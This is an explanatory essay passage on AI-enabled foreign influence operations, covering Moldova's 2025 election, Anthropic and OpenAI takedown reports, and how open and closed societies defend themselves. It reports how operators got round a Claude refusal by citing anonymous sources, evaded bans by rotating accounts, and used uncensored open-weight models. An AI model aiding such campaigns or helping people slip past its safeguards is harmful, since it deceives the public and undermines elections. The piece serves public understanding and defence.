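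Before the 2025 election, the government pursued the money behind such schemes, and the EU sent specialists to help. Six days before the vote, police searched about 250 places and detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plan for riots. Election officials barred two parties in the final days, citing illegal funding. The governing pro-European party won about 50% of the vote and kept its majority.

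International observers found the election competitive but said that foreign interference, illegal money and disinformation had marred the campaign. They also criticized the late bans, which were part of Moldova's defense but made the election less democratic by leaving the parties little chance to appeal.

The result shows that a prepared country can hold a competitive election under heavy attack. Nobody knows how Moldovans would have voted without Russian interference, or with the interference and no defense, so it is unclear how much of the attack the defense neutralized. Most of the known defensive measures were ordinary police work and election law, so the case provides little evidence about defensive AI.

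AI did play a part in the attack. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used the company's model Claude to write articles and amplified invented claims about Moldova's president before the vote. The one post Anthropic matched exactly had about 2,000 views on Telegram. The report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted from December 2025 onward, so the ban came at least two months after the election, too late to affect it.

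### What AI companies can see

An AI company may see an influence campaign while its operators are still choosing targets and drafting material, whereas a social media platform usually sees it once the posts are circulating. Anthropic describes nine influence operations that it found and removed, run by or on behalf of governments, political groups and private firms with paying clients.

Anthropic and OpenAI use the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six, to estimate how far each operation spread. An operation in category one stays within a single community on a single platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. Anthropic put one of its nine cases in category one, three in category two, three in category three and one in category four. It did not rate the ninth, which involved Russian state media.

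OpenAI's ratings used to be similarly low, with few campaigns above category two. The two campaigns in its October 2026 report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, received higher ratings. The table shows the rated cases from both companies' recent reports that involved Russia, Iran or the United Arab Emirates.

| Operator | Main method | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Russian group targeting Latin America | Fake think tank, forged documents and recordings | 5 |
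| Operators in Iran, probably working for hire | Seven fake journalists | 4 |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts for a local radio station | 4 |
| Three Iranian state-aligned institutions | Propaganda manuals and fake independent voices | 3 |
| Operator linked to UAE officials | About 300 fake accounts, ghostwritten UN testimony | 3 |
| Russian accounts promoting the Burke Institute | Fake experts and copied research | 3 (low end) |

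China is missing from the table, but OpenAI also banned two groups of accounts that probably came from there, according to its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

The Latin American group ran a supposed research center through an invented director called Mia Clark. It hired local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* that during protests in Bolivia, the group released a fake recording of a water company employee claiming that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government had to deny the claim.

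The group also claimed to have posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one such event took place. A Polish article about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

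These ratings measure how far a story spread, not how many people believed it, so a politician's response can raise an operation's category even if no voter changes their mind. AI also did only part of the work. OpenAI found that the Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, and less often to generate fake material.

The operations that spread furthest relied on established outlets rather than fake accounts. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen publications, one with nearly two million Facebook followers, while their social media comments attracted little attention. Anthropic likewise found the widest genuine reach where state-run radio and television carried the material. This fits Simon and Altay's argument that trust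 and attention are scarcer than content. It also means an editor who checks whether a new contributor exists can stop an operation that an AI company has missed.

### Where the companies' view ends

A ban can come long after an operation begins. The first Iranian article that OpenAI found appeared in July 2025 and the last in October 2026, so the operation ran for about 15 months.

Banned operators can also return or move to another company. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to generate fake news. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian operation that returned to ChatGPT after a ban and used it to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. When a campaign uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of it. Companies can help each other by sharing tips. Anthropic, for example, found an operation in Kenya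 because OpenAI had warned it about suspicious activity.

A model's refusals are easier to get around than a ban. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, so the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources. The refusal may have protected those people, but the propaganda continued.

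Bans don't affect operators who run open-weight models. By 2025, CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites, was using its own uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3, according to the security firm Recorded Future. The Iranian and Chinese agent campaigns described earlier mostly used Chinese models. A country has to rely on platforms, newsrooms and its own government to counter such operators, so cuts to government offices do more harm.

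The companies' findings may also misrepresent influence operations as a whole, because they cover only operators who chose a monitored model and got caught. More careful operators may do better. None of Anthropic's nine cases originated in the United States, although the Pentagon also runs influence campaigns. American officials may not have used Claude for those campaigns, but an American company would also find it harder to expose its own government than a foreign one.

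### Open and closed societies

A government that controls its internet can keep most foreign persuasion out. China blocks the main Western social networks and chatbots, and requires public AI services to follow the Communist Party's political line. Russia has blocked Facebook and Instagram since 2022. In the earlier example, an attacker pays $2 in fake accounts for each conversation. If censors closed nine in ten accounts before anyone replied, each conversation would cost $20.

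Democracies can't copy this without giving up much of what they are defending. A system that hides foreign arguments could also hide the opposition's, and citizens have a right to hear foreign views. Democracies do sometimes block foreign media, as the EU did when it banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. But they can usually act against deceptive conduct instead, by removing fake identities and exposing hidden foreign money.

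Open societies have an advantage in finding deception because many independent people look for it. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organization, gave Anthropic the tip that exposed the operation in the Central African Republic. An Ecuadorian fact-checker challenged one of the Latin American group's fake videos months before OpenAI reported on it. A government that jails such people also loses their warnings about foreign deception.

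Citizens can also get around government censorship with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Russian and Iranian propagandists used them to reach American chatbots that are unavailable in their countries. But most citizens won't go to that trouble, so closed states probably have a real advantage in protecting their publics.

### When a closed state misinforms its own leaders

That advantage may not extend to leaders. Officials who fear punishment tell a ruler what he wants to hear, and a censored press can't correct them. During China's Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones. The state took grain based on those figures, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people. In March 2022, US officials said Vladimir Putin's advisers were afraid to tell him how badly the invasion of Ukraine was going, though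 the US government had an interest in making that claim.

A foreign deceiver could exploit this weakness by forging evidence for something the ruler already believes. Staff who doubted the forgery would risk their careers by objecting, and no newspaper could investigate it.

AI might make the problem worse. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that an authoritarian government's AI can learn from distorted data and then reinforce the government's mistakes. AI can also help subordinates mislead their superiors. In some of the reports they wrote with ChatGPT, the Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they had not caused. Whoever read those reports may have thought the campaign was more successful than it was.

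An AI adviser could help a dictator by reporting bad news that officials hide, because it has no career to protect. It would need accurate data, though, and developers who were not afraid to let it contradict the ruler.

Democratic leaders can also be badly wrong. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American and British leaders relied on false intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, some of it from an Iraqi defector who later admitted lying. A free press did not prevent the war, but journalists and official inquiries later established that the intelligence was wrong. An open society protects its leaders better than a closed one only if someone can challenge the evidence before they act and the leaders are willing to listen.
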